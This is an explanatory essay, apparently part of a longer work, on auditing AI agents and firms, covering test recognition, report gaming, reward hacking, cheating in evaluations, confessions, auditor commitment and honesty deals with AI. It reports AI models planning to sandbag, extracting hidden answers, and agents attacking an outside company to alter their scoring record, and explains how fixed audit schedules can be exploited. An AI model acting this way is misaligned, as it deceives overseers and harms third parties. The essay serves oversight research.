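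An auditor with a limited budget should therefore worry less about tests that look artificial than about real tasks with features that no test has, which it can copy into its tests. If a genuine-looking payment appears in one in ten real tasks and one in ten tests, the agent learns nothing from seeing one, and the chance of harm goes back to 3.9%. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for agents that would rather do nothing than behave well. If every clue the agent might see appears in tests with at least some fixed probability, enough tests will still catch almost all such agents. Some real features, such as access to a power station, are hard to copy. The approach also assumes that the auditor notices misbehaviour when it sees it, which matters because an agent that can make harm look like an honest mistake has less need to recognise the test.

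### Whether AI models recognise tests

Current AI models are somewhere in the middle of that table. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), had models sort about 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Models have improved a lot since then.

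Recognising a test matters to the auditor only if it changes what the model does. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report Anthropic published with the model, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with suspecting a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found in preliminary trials that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it could learn little about the model's intentions without much further work.

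Recognition can sometimes help the auditor. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude 3.7, after it had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this was probably a test of its honesty and answered correctly. A model that suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, is close to the ideal case of an agent that can't tell tests from real use. The auditor therefore needs to count how often a model mentions being tested in real use as well as in tests, although these counts miss any suspicion the model doesn't state.

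Disguising tests can also discourage concealment. Suppose an agent gains permissions worth 30 by looking weak, and loses 1 for every real task it deliberately fails. If it recognises the ten tests among a hundred tasks, it can fail those and work normally on the rest. If it can't, it has to fail all ninety real tasks too, because a single success would prove its ability, so it would lose 90 to gain 30. But an agent of ability 5 that wants to pass for a 3 needs to fail only the tasks above level 3. If ordinary work includes just ten of those, it loses only 10 to gain 30. The higher the auditor sets its tests, the rarer such tasks are in ordinary work, and the less the agent loses by hiding.

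## Gaming the record between and during audits

An agent can game the record without filing a plainly false report or learning anything about the tests. It needs only some freedom to choose what to measure, when to measure it and whom to include. Suppose a supplier can measure the quality of its goods in five reasonable ways, and each month reports whichever figure is highest. If the five estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the highest is about 4.7 points too high on average. The supplier could defend any one month's figure, but a year of them would mislead an auditor.

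### Twelve rounds of plausible reports

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this kind of behaviour over twelve rounds. A firm has a true score between 0 and 1, such as a measure of how fairly it moderates online content, and the score moves slightly at random each round. The firm reports a score and the size of the sample behind it, either 1,000 or 100. The auditor commits in advance to an audit policy that the firm knows. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true score and objects only if the gap between the true and reported scores is too large to be due to chance.

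For a reported score *m* and a sample of *n*, the largest gap the auditor tolerates is

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*).

The multiplier of 1.96 gives an honest firm about a 5% chance of a false alarm at each audit. With a reported score of 0.5, the tolerance is 0.031 for a sample of 1,000 and 0.098 for a sample of 100, because cutting the sample tenfold widens the tolerance by the square root of ten. An upward bias of 0.05 therefore exceeds the tolerance for the larger sample but falls within it for any sample of 384 or fewer. The tolerance is the same in both directions, so a firm that wanted to look worse than it is could also use a small sample to hide a downward bias.

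The firm follows one of five strategies:

- Delay: it reports its score from two rounds earlier.
- Drift: it adds 0.05 to every score, for example by always using the more flattering of two definitions.
- Cherry-pick: it draws five estimates and reports the highest.
- Attrition: whenever its true score is below 0.40, it cuts the sample to 100 and adds 0.05.
- OffAuditDrift: it reports honestly in the rounds the auditor plans to check and adds 0.05 in all the others.

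The auditor also has five policies. It can check only the sixth round, every third round, or four rounds that it picks at random and announces. Under the sample-size floor, it checks every third round and objects to any sample below 500. Under the suspicion rule, it plans to check the fifth and ninth rounds, but if it finds a gap above 0.04, it checks every round from then on.

Burnat and Davidson measure harm by multiplying the bias by the sample size in each unaudited round and adding up the results. For example, a bias of 0.05 in a sample of 1,000 people causes harm of 50 per round, or 400 over eight unaudited rounds.

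| Audit policy | Drift first caught | Harm from Drift | Attrition first caught | OffAuditDrift first caught | Harm from OffAuditDrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth round only | Round 6 | 550 | Never | Never | 550 |
| Every third round | Round 3 | 400 | Never | Never | 400 |
| Four announced random rounds | Round 2.3 on average | 400 | Never | Never | 400 |
| Every third round, with a floor | Round 3 | 400 | Round 3 | Never | 400 |
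| Suspicion rule | Round 5 | 200 | Never | Never | 500 |

The Attrition results come from runs in which the true score starts at 0.30, so that the firm cuts its sample every round. Delay achieves little in these simulations because the score is as likely to rise as to fall. If it fell by 0.02 every round, a two-round delay would make each report 0.04 too high.

### What the floor and the suspicion rule repair

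The floor exposes Attrition at the first audit, since a sample of 100 is below 500 whatever score the firm reports. It would also flag an honest firm that had only 300 cases to report. Burnat and Davidson give this as one reason regulators rarely set such a floor, along with the risk that someone will challenge any particular number in court as arbitrary. A firm that meets the floor exactly can still add 0.04 every round, because the tolerance at 500 is 0.044.

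Catching Attrition doesn't reduce the harm to people the firm leaves out of the sample. When the auditor checks every third round, moving from Drift to Attrition cuts harm to people inside the sample from 400 to 39, mostly because the sample is smaller. Harm to people outside it rises from 0 to 534, and stays at 534 even when the floor exposes the firm.

An auditor could also judge the record as a whole. If the firm draws a new sample of 100 each round, four audits together amount to a sample of 400, and the tolerance for the average gap is 0.049. With twelve audits, it would fall to 0.028. A bias that fits inside the tolerance every time would show up in the average.

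The suspicion rule catches Drift two rounds later than checking every third round does, but it halves the harm, from 400 to 200, because it audits eight rounds instead of four. Eight audits on a fixed schedule would also leave harm of 200, so the rule's advantage is that an honest firm normally faces only two. This reduction in harm also depends on the firm continuing to add 0.05 after the auditor catches it. If the firm stopped when caught, the harm would be 100 with a check every third round and 200 under the suspicion rule.

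More audits also mean more false alarms. Over four audits, an honest firm has up to an 18.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor can bring this chance below 5% by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50, but then takes about one and a half rounds longer to catch a cherry-picker.

Neither repair works against OffAuditDrift, because both respond to what the auditor finds in the rounds it checks, and in those rounds the firm reports the true score from a full sample. The suspicion rule does worse than checking every third round because it starts with only two audits and their results never trigger more. Keeping the audit dates secret would remove the firm's protection. If the firm added 0.05 in eight of twelve rounds, the chance that four randomly placed audits would all miss those rounds would be 1 in 495.

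Burnat and Davidson also prove that if an auditor relies on the tolerance alone and announces its schedule, a firm can always get away with a bias between 0.031 and 0.098. The firm uses the unaudited rounds, or small samples if every round is audited.

The simulated firms follow fixed strategies, don't react to being caught and never combine two tricks. A fully public schedule is also the worst case for the auditor. Burnat and Davidson based their settings on published statistics about content moderation in the European Union, but didn't use any firm's actual reports. The benchmark therefore identifies weaknesses in audit policies without measuring how often firms exploit them. It represents every favourable choice of definition as a number added to the true figure, so it treats a defensible choice the same way as a lie.

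### Effort moves to what the auditor measures

The firm in the benchmark changes only its reports, but an agent can also change its work so that the parts the auditor measures improve at the expense of the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a job has several parts, rewards based on measured results draw effort away from the parts that are hard to measure.

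*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI systems. Let *w* be the true value of some part of the work, *r* the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and *λ* the degree to which the score, rather than the auditor's real aims, drives the agent. The agent weights a measured part by *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*, and an unmeasured part by only (1 − *λ*)*w*.

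Raising the reward on a narrow test can improve the test results while making the work as a whole worse. Suppose a job has two equally valuable parts, the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. An even split is best. If the auditor measures only the first part, with *w* and *r* both 1 and *λ* at one half, the agent puts 80 units into that part and 20 into the other. Compared with an even split, the measured part is 26% better, but the whole job is 5% worse. If the auditor triples the reward for the measured part, the split becomes 94 and 6, and the whole job is 14% worse than with an even split.

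Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations cover a shrinking share of the work as AI systems get more tools. Tools can interact in pairs, so the number of things that can go wrong grows with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, 20 tools create 210 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. Evaluators who can check five per tool would cover 48% of them with 20 tools and 10% with 100. Their proof assumes that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

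This result concerns the number of tools, not ability. Wang and Huang separately assume that coverage also falls as ability grows, which they call plausible but not undeniable. They use this assumption to support a conjecture that agents above some level of ability will start to undermine the evaluation itself.

METR's experience gives the assumption some support, because the best models outgrew even its enlarged test suite. But coverage depends on how fast evaluators build tests as well as how fast models improve. METR was also short of hard tasks, which is different from leaving whole aspects of the work untested.

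Even if coverage falls, gaming need not get worse, because an evaluation that measures nothing can't draw effort away from anything. Wang and Huang claim that gaming grows without limit, but their model implies this only with a further assumption. The table extends the example above to a job with many equally valuable parts.

| Share of the job that the auditor measures | Value lost if the reward per measured part stays the same | Value lost if the total reward stays the same |
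|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

The danger comes from tying the same total reward to a shrinking part of the job. When tests cover less of what matters, an auditor can limit the damage by tying less reward to the score.

### How to score an attempt that cheated

An auditor that catches an agent exploiting a fault in a test must still decide what result to record. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

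| How METR treats a detected cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The Decoder points out that, depending on this choice, Sol's time horizon is either below or far above that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours.

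The way an auditor counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if the auditor counts cheating as failure, 50% if the auditor discards those attempts, and 70% if the auditor counts cheating as success. Its time horizon could therefore be shorter than eight hours, exactly eight, or longer, respectively.

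No scoring rule can show how the model would have performed without cheating. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, though it may have cheated only because that was easier. Discarding cheats left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. To find out more, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tests again.

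The rule also affects whether an agent gains by cheating. Suppose an agent wants to pass as many tests as possible, and a cheat has a 20% chance of working unnoticed. If the auditor treats a detected cheat like any other failure, the agent does best to cheat on every task it has less than a 20% chance of solving honestly. Harder tests contain more such tasks, so escalation increases the incentive to cheat.

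If the auditor discards tasks on which it detects cheating, an agent can still raise its score by cheating. Suppose the model in the example would have failed all four tasks it cheated on. It would have scored 30% honestly, but discarding those tasks raises its score to 50%. Counting cheats as failures instead lets an agent that wants to look weak lower its score by deliberately cheating clumsily enough to be caught.

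If the auditor deducted a point for each detected cheat, cheating would lose points on average in the 20% case, since the agent would gain a point one time in five and lose one the other four. But the deduction would also make the score a worse measure of ability, so the auditor should record the penalty separately.

A record with no cheating can also be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misconduct. METR would be more worried by a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

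### When agents attack the record

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability communicated through a message board they had improvised. Of these, 684 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models their decision to attack.

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Graber cites OpenAI's count that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no model had ever solved. The agents soon found a shortcut to the right answers, but they doubted that the scorer would accept answers obtained that way. According to the benchmark's published description, a second check would examine how an agent had reached its answer. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about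 the scorer or access to it. The version OpenAI was running didn't include the second check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

A mean field game is a model of many similar agents in which each responds to the state of the whole crowd and not to particular members. In Graber's model, an agent with a shortcut answer believes with probability *π* that the scorer checks how it got the answer. It therefore expects to be paid with probability 1 − *π*. By attacking, it may manage to alter the record, which happens at rate *ψ* and guarantees payment. Or it may be caught, which it expects at rate *η*, and then it gets nothing. Leaving aside any benefit to other agents, attacking pays only if *πψ* is greater than (1 − *π*)*η*, which means that

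*π* > *η* / (*η* + *ψ*).

If *ψ* is 0.3 per hour and *η* is 0.1, an agent attacks when it thinks a check is more than 25% likely. Making capture nine times as likely (*η* = 0.9) raises that threshold to 75%. Making the record thirty times harder to alter (*ψ* = 0.01 per hour) instead raises it to 91%. If nobody can alter the record, no agent attacks unless it is certain of a check.

The auditor therefore faces a tradeoff in what it tells the agents about its checks. Agents have more reason to tamper with the evidence if they believe the auditor carefully checks how they get their answers. They have no reason to tamper if they believe nobody checks, but then they can cheat freely and the test becomes worthless. In the one-round condition, more checking always makes lying less attractive, but this assumes that the agent can't reach the evidence.

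Making the published rules and the actual scorer match wouldn't solve this. If OpenAI had made the scorer as strict as the rules described, the agents' beliefs would have been the same, and if it had told them the scorer was lenient, they would have known they could cheat. Graber recommends keeping records where agents can't alter them and making detection credible, for instance with decoy files that raise an alarm when an agent uses them.

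Graber acknowledges that the first recommendation follows almost by definition, because altering the record is the only benefit of attacking in the model. Nobody has measured what the agents believed. A version of the model in which the agents don't influence each other explains the growth of the attack about as well as any other. It also takes the times of six technical discoveries from the incident instead of predicting them. The model doesn't describe the few coordinating agents responsible for those discoveries.

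### Rewarding confessions separately

An auditor that can't prevent shortcuts may still be able to get agents to admit them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, then writes a report listing the instructions it should have followed and assessing whether it did. During training, the report earns a separate reward based only on its honesty, which doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses nothing by admitting it.

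*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on a task but not in its confession, even if it could fool the judge of either. If an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, training favours the trick. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can easily show how it did so. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, training favours the honest confession.

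OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the number was wrong, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

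Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average 4.4% chance that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess. As worded, this is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

Confessions don't stop an agent from cheating, since it keeps both the reward for its answer and the reward for confessing. They also fail when a model doesn't realise it made a mistake, which OpenAI says accounts for almost all the missed cases. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess only to what the auditor thinks to ask about. In their tests, confessions were often worse evidence for a monitor than the model's written reasoning, although some of those tests weren't about wrongdoing. OpenAI's own researchers produced all these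 results, and the company describes the original experiment as a small proof of concept.

The arrangement also protects the model only during training. A model that cares about later rounds has a reason to hide its shortcuts again if an auditor later uses its confession to restrict it.

Confessions seem to help less with concealment. In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training made models more likely to admit most kinds of misbehaviour, but apparently less likely to admit underperforming on purpose. In the test for this, the model was warned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. But an auditor looking for hidden ability needs to know whether the errors were deliberate, and learns little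 beyond the score from an admission that leaves this out.

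## Whether the auditor keeps its word

A model that admits a shortcut during training relies on its developer not to use the admission against it later. Most of the schemes described so far depend on similar promises. The auditor has to carry out audits that cost money, give the rewards it offered for honesty, and be more lenient with agents that confess than with agents it catches. Once an agent has told the truth, the auditor often gains by breaking these promises.

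### When honesty makes audits pointless

Suppose a buyer pays 10 extra for goods of quality 4, and checking a claim costs it 5. If it accepts a false claim of quality 4, it loses 50, the extra 10 plus 40 in damage from faulty goods. A liar caught by a check loses the extra payment and pays a fine of 40 to the state. By the one-round condition, the buyer can keep every supplier honest by checking one claim in five. But if every supplier is honest, the checks never find a lie, so the buyer would rather save the money. Once suppliers expect it to stop checking, they lie.

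In equilibrium, suppliers sometimes lie and the buyer sometimes checks. An undetected lie costs the buyer 50 and a check costs 5, so the buyer is willing to check only if at least a tenth of claims are false. Suppliers are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the buyer checks exactly one claim in five. The buyer therefore checks as often as it would if it could commit, but a tenth of claims are still false. Checks and undetected lies cost it an average of 5 per claim, compared with 1 under commitment.

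A larger fine doesn't reduce the lying. If the fine rises to 90, the buyer can halve its checks, but a tenth of claims are still false. That share depends only on how much a check costs the buyer and how much it saves the buyer.

An auditor that can't commit may audit more than one that can. *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Khalil, 1991) studies a principal who hires a producer with privately known costs and waits until after production to decide whether to audit. The principal audits at random and can't ensure that the producer always reports its costs truthfully. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) reports that an audit is more likely than it would be with commitment. Under the best contract, a high-cost producer also makes more than it would if the principal knew its costs.

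The supplier example suggests why raising the stakes might help. If the buyer raises the premium for a 4 from 10 to 20, a false claim costs it 60, so it is willing to check even when only one claim in twelve is false. The supplier is also more tempted to lie, so the buyer checks one claim in three instead of one in five. The buyer hears fewer lies but overpays every honest supplier.

Insurance has a similar distortion. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* models an insurer that can't commit to investigating claims and policyholders who can misstate the size of a loss but can't invent an accident. Policyholders don't always tell the truth, and the best contract pays more than the loss when it is large and, on average, less than the loss when it is small.

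### Inspections on a visible schedule

From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saved money by letting aircraft manufacturers certify more of their own work. By 2018, Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) use this case in *Relational Enforcement* to introduce the question of what keeps an inspector inspecting when it trusts the firm.

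In their model, a firm has to meet a standard, such as keeping a bank's risk controls in working order. Meeting it takes continual effort, and even a firm that tries can fall out of compliance, usually for a while. The firm always knows whether it is complying and reports its status to a regulator, which can verify the report only by paying for an inspection. The firm sees every inspection.

The regulator can't commit, yet there is an equilibrium in which the firm always makes the effort and reports every breach at once. While the firm reports compliance, the regulator inspects on a fixed cycle, even though it knows what it will find. It pays for these inspections because the firm would notice if it skipped one, conclude that the regulator had stopped watching, and stop making the effort.

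Random dates wouldn't save the regulator anything, because the firm couldn't tell a skipped inspection from one due later. The regulator will choose a date at random only if every possible date leaves it equally well off, and then it does just as well by always inspecting on the earliest one.

*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle 2024), the published version, gives formulas for the best schedule. The example here uses those formulas with invented values. Effort costs the firm 1 a year, and the discount rate is 10% a year. Shocks arrive once a year on average, and a firm that makes the effort is compliant after a shock nine times in ten. The firm would rather leave than face a total loss above 30. Under the resulting schedule, the regulator inspects after every 2.4 years of unbroken compliance. A firm that admits a breach pays an immediate fine that depends on when the breach happens,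 plus 1.6 a year until it recovers.

| Years since the last inspection | Immediate fine for admitting a new breach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 9.2 |
| 2.4, just before the next inspection | 13.8 |

The fine has to rise because a firm can hide a breach and hope to recover in time. A breach at the start of the cycle has about an 82% chance of being over by the inspection. Just before the inspection, disclosing a breach costs the firm as much as being caught. Achim and Knoepfle compare this with a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early and suspends inspections until they have corrected them.

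A fixed schedule works only if a breach tends to last. If shocks came five times a year in the example, the regulator would have to inspect after 0.7 years instead of 2.4. As breaches become shorter, the cost of inspections grows without limit. The supplier that skips safety checks until December could still exploit a known date.

A regulator that could commit to random dates would need less than a fifth as many inspections as the predictable schedule requires. With the same values, a constant 6.9% chance of an inspection each year would be enough, or about one every 14 or 15 years of reported compliance. Under random inspections, a firm that admits a breach pays a flat 1.2 a year with no immediate fine. Hiding the breach saves that 1.2 but carries a 6.9% annual risk of losing 17.8, an expected loss of 1.2 a year.

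The result rests on the assumption that a breakdown would be worse for the regulator than carrying out the inspections. A regulator whose officials suffer little when a firm stops complying has no such reason to keep inspecting. Achim and Knoepfle also consider only equilibria in which the firm reports honestly. They suspect that allowing some false reports wouldn't make random inspections worthwhile, but they haven't proved it.

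### Making random audits believable

An auditor can make random audits credible by letting one body choose the dates and another bear the cost, because the body that decides on an audit then saves nothing by skipping it. Achim and Knoepfle give the example of German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules the audits and the Bundesbank carries them out.

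An outside agency given the whole job would be just as tempted to skip audits. Paying the auditor for each inspection works only if the payment matches the inspection's true cost to the auditor. With a lower payment the auditor still skips inspections, and with a higher one it does too many.

An auditor with many agents can also inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results. If a regulator of 1,000 compliant firms promised an annual inspection rate of 6.9%, it would have to carry out about 69 inspections a year. No single firm could tell whether the regulator had skipped its inspection, but anyone could count the published reports. Achim and Knoepfle note that the Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021.

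Records matter more as selection becomes more random. In December 2020, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, was reportedly planning more random selection. Wagner and Knoepfle warned that combining this with weaker reporting standards could undermine its oversight in the long run. They also considered public lotteries and joint coin tosses, which would let a firm verify the draw, but thought them implausible between a regulator and the firms it supervises.

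A government that can't commit to a tax-audit policy can also delegate it. In *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989), the government hands the policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly visible totals. This achieves the same welfare as full commitment, and the government would do worse if it kept control and committed itself to those totals.

In *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015), the agent reports to a mediator instead of to the principal. The mediator assigns a contract and recommends whether the principal should audit. Whatever type the agent reports, the mediator sometimes assigns the contract that comes with an audit. The principal therefore can't be sure from this contract what the agent reported, so it can still learn something from an audit.

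All of these arrangements require the outside party to be honest. In *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study an auditor that may collude with the agent. If the auditor's independence is easy to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even very heavy penalties for fraud can't make auditing worthwhile. They use this result to explain the demand for independent external auditors.

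### When the polluter hires the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested several safeguards for auditor independence in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to submit regular pollution audits by private firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported a violation risked losing the client.

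The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched that team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

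The one-round condition also applies to an auditor tempted to file a false report. If a false pass secures a future fee worth 10, and the regulator back-checks one report in five, the penalty for a mismatch must be at least 40. Random assignment reduces the temptation, because a pleased client can't rehire the auditor. A plant could still offer a bribe, so back-checks remain useful.

Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked at the same time, so their results show that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The response also depended on the regulator acting on accurate reports, because otherwise the plants would have had little reason to clean up.

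### Auditors of AI developers

AI developers have more control over their auditors than companies in most industries do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies use only public information and products. When a developer does share private information, it usually negotiates an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the findings.

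Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers of an audit still have to take on trust. A first-level audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. This is roughly the best that current practice offers, and they recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors get more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally.

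At the fourth level, auditors monitor continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth level is yet feasible. Until they are, a developer that tries to hide a capability may be able to pass an honest audit.

To stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would take the choice away from the developer. But few organisations currently have the expertise to audit an advanced AI developer, so there would be few to choose from, and some of those might already work for the developer.

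Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain from a growing market for audits. They also know the current arrangements at first hand from this work.

The developer's loss from a bad result matters as much as who pays the auditor. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw, and reporting it would cause a delay that loses the developer 20. If the developer hides the flaw, an audit has a one in four chance of finding it, and the developer would then lose 60. Hiding the flaw therefore loses only 15 on average. The auditor can make honesty worthwhile by finding at least one in three hidden flaws, or by offering developers who report flaws a route to release that limits their loss to 15 or less.

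The proposal lets companies correct factual errors before an audit is final and publish summaries that leave out sensitive details. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report. A developer would then have less to lose if an auditor found something bad, but the public might not learn about it. Audit findings would carry conditions and lapse when those no longer hold, so a company couldn't, for example, keep relying on a good result after a major change to its model.

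### Promises to AI systems

An AI system has less reason than a company to trust its auditor, because the auditor may control almost everything the system sees and remembers. *Being honest with AIs*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a model offered payment for evidence that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developers' goals. Developers regularly test models in invented situations, so the model could reasonably suspect that the offer was another test, in which case it would give away the evidence and never receive the payment.

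Disguised tests make this harder, because if an auditor's tests look exactly like real work, its genuine offers will also look like tests.

People who favour such deals argue that a misaligned system may have little to gain by keeping quiet, because early systems would probably fail if they tried to seize power, and better systems will soon replace them. Suppose a system thinks hiding its aims gives it a 1% chance of gaining 1,000 and otherwise gains it nothing, so hiding is worth 10 on average. A promised payment of 20 is better if the system thinks the developer is more than 50% likely to pay. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, the payment has to exceed 100. A system with a 20% chance of success would want more than 200 even from a developer it trusted completely.

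Redwood Research proposes three ways to make such offers more credible:

- Developers would refuse to run experiments involving fake deals, although they could continue other kinds of deceptive testing.
- They would choose a particular string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present.
- They would compensate a model later if it harmed its own interests by helping them, particularly if they had deceived it.

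The third proposal depends on someone eventually finding out what the model did and working out what it lost. It has the advantage that a model can start helping without first negotiating and so revealing its aims.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary AI company. The company promises not to lie to its models in any statement between two special tags. Software removes the tags from users' messages, so outsiders can't use them to pose as the company. The company logs every use of the tags, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter. Employees may report violations without fear of retaliation.

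There are two exceptions. Training text may contain the tags next to false statements, so that models can learn from public discussion of the policy. The company may also test some models with false statements between the tags if it can't keep the tags out of users' messages, but it must first train those models not to trust the tags.

The draft is less firm about compensation. The company says only that it intends to compensate models for harm they suffer by helping, if it can do so without seriously damaging its other interests. It does promise to keep the weights of deployed models, and records of the situations in which it deceived a model, so that it can compensate them later. Forethought hasn't settled how firmly each rule would bind the company or how the company could change the policy, and says that any real policy should be clear about both. A model deciding whether to confess would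 need to know whether the company could later withdraw its protection.

Even when a company's policy is clear, the model must judge whether the company follows it. Redwood Research knows of no cryptographic method that would let a language model verify the sender of a message entirely within its own computation. The model would need an outside tool, which the developer could tamper with. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion would be hard to fake, but the developer chooses the text from which the model learns about that discussion.

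Two researchers tried a small version of such a deal in May 2025. They offered AI models shares of a $100 prize for reporting their own misalignment, with larger shares for more important and convincing evidence. Each model had five attempts and could say how it wanted its share spent. Only two models claimed a prize, Gemini 2.0 Flash once and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five attempts. They admitted to minor or familiar faults, such as producing biased text and making things up. The researchers divided the money equally among the six reports and spent it as the models had asked. They made one donation, to a research institute, in cryptocurrency so that anyone could verify it.

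The trial doesn't show that payment makes models more honest. In earlier runs, the researchers told the models they were in a test and would receive nothing, and the models appeared to behave much the same. Nobody knew whether the models that denied being misaligned were telling the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro also pointed out that the offer gave it a reason to make its faults sound worse than they were. A bounty meant to discourage concealment can therefore encourage exaggeration, unless the auditor pays only for faults it can verify.

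The researchers planned to repeat the offer every month and keep a public list of payments, partly to build a reputation for keeping promises. The list could work for models as published inspection reports do for firms, except that a firm can look up the reports itself, while a model may know of the payments only through text its developer chose to show it.
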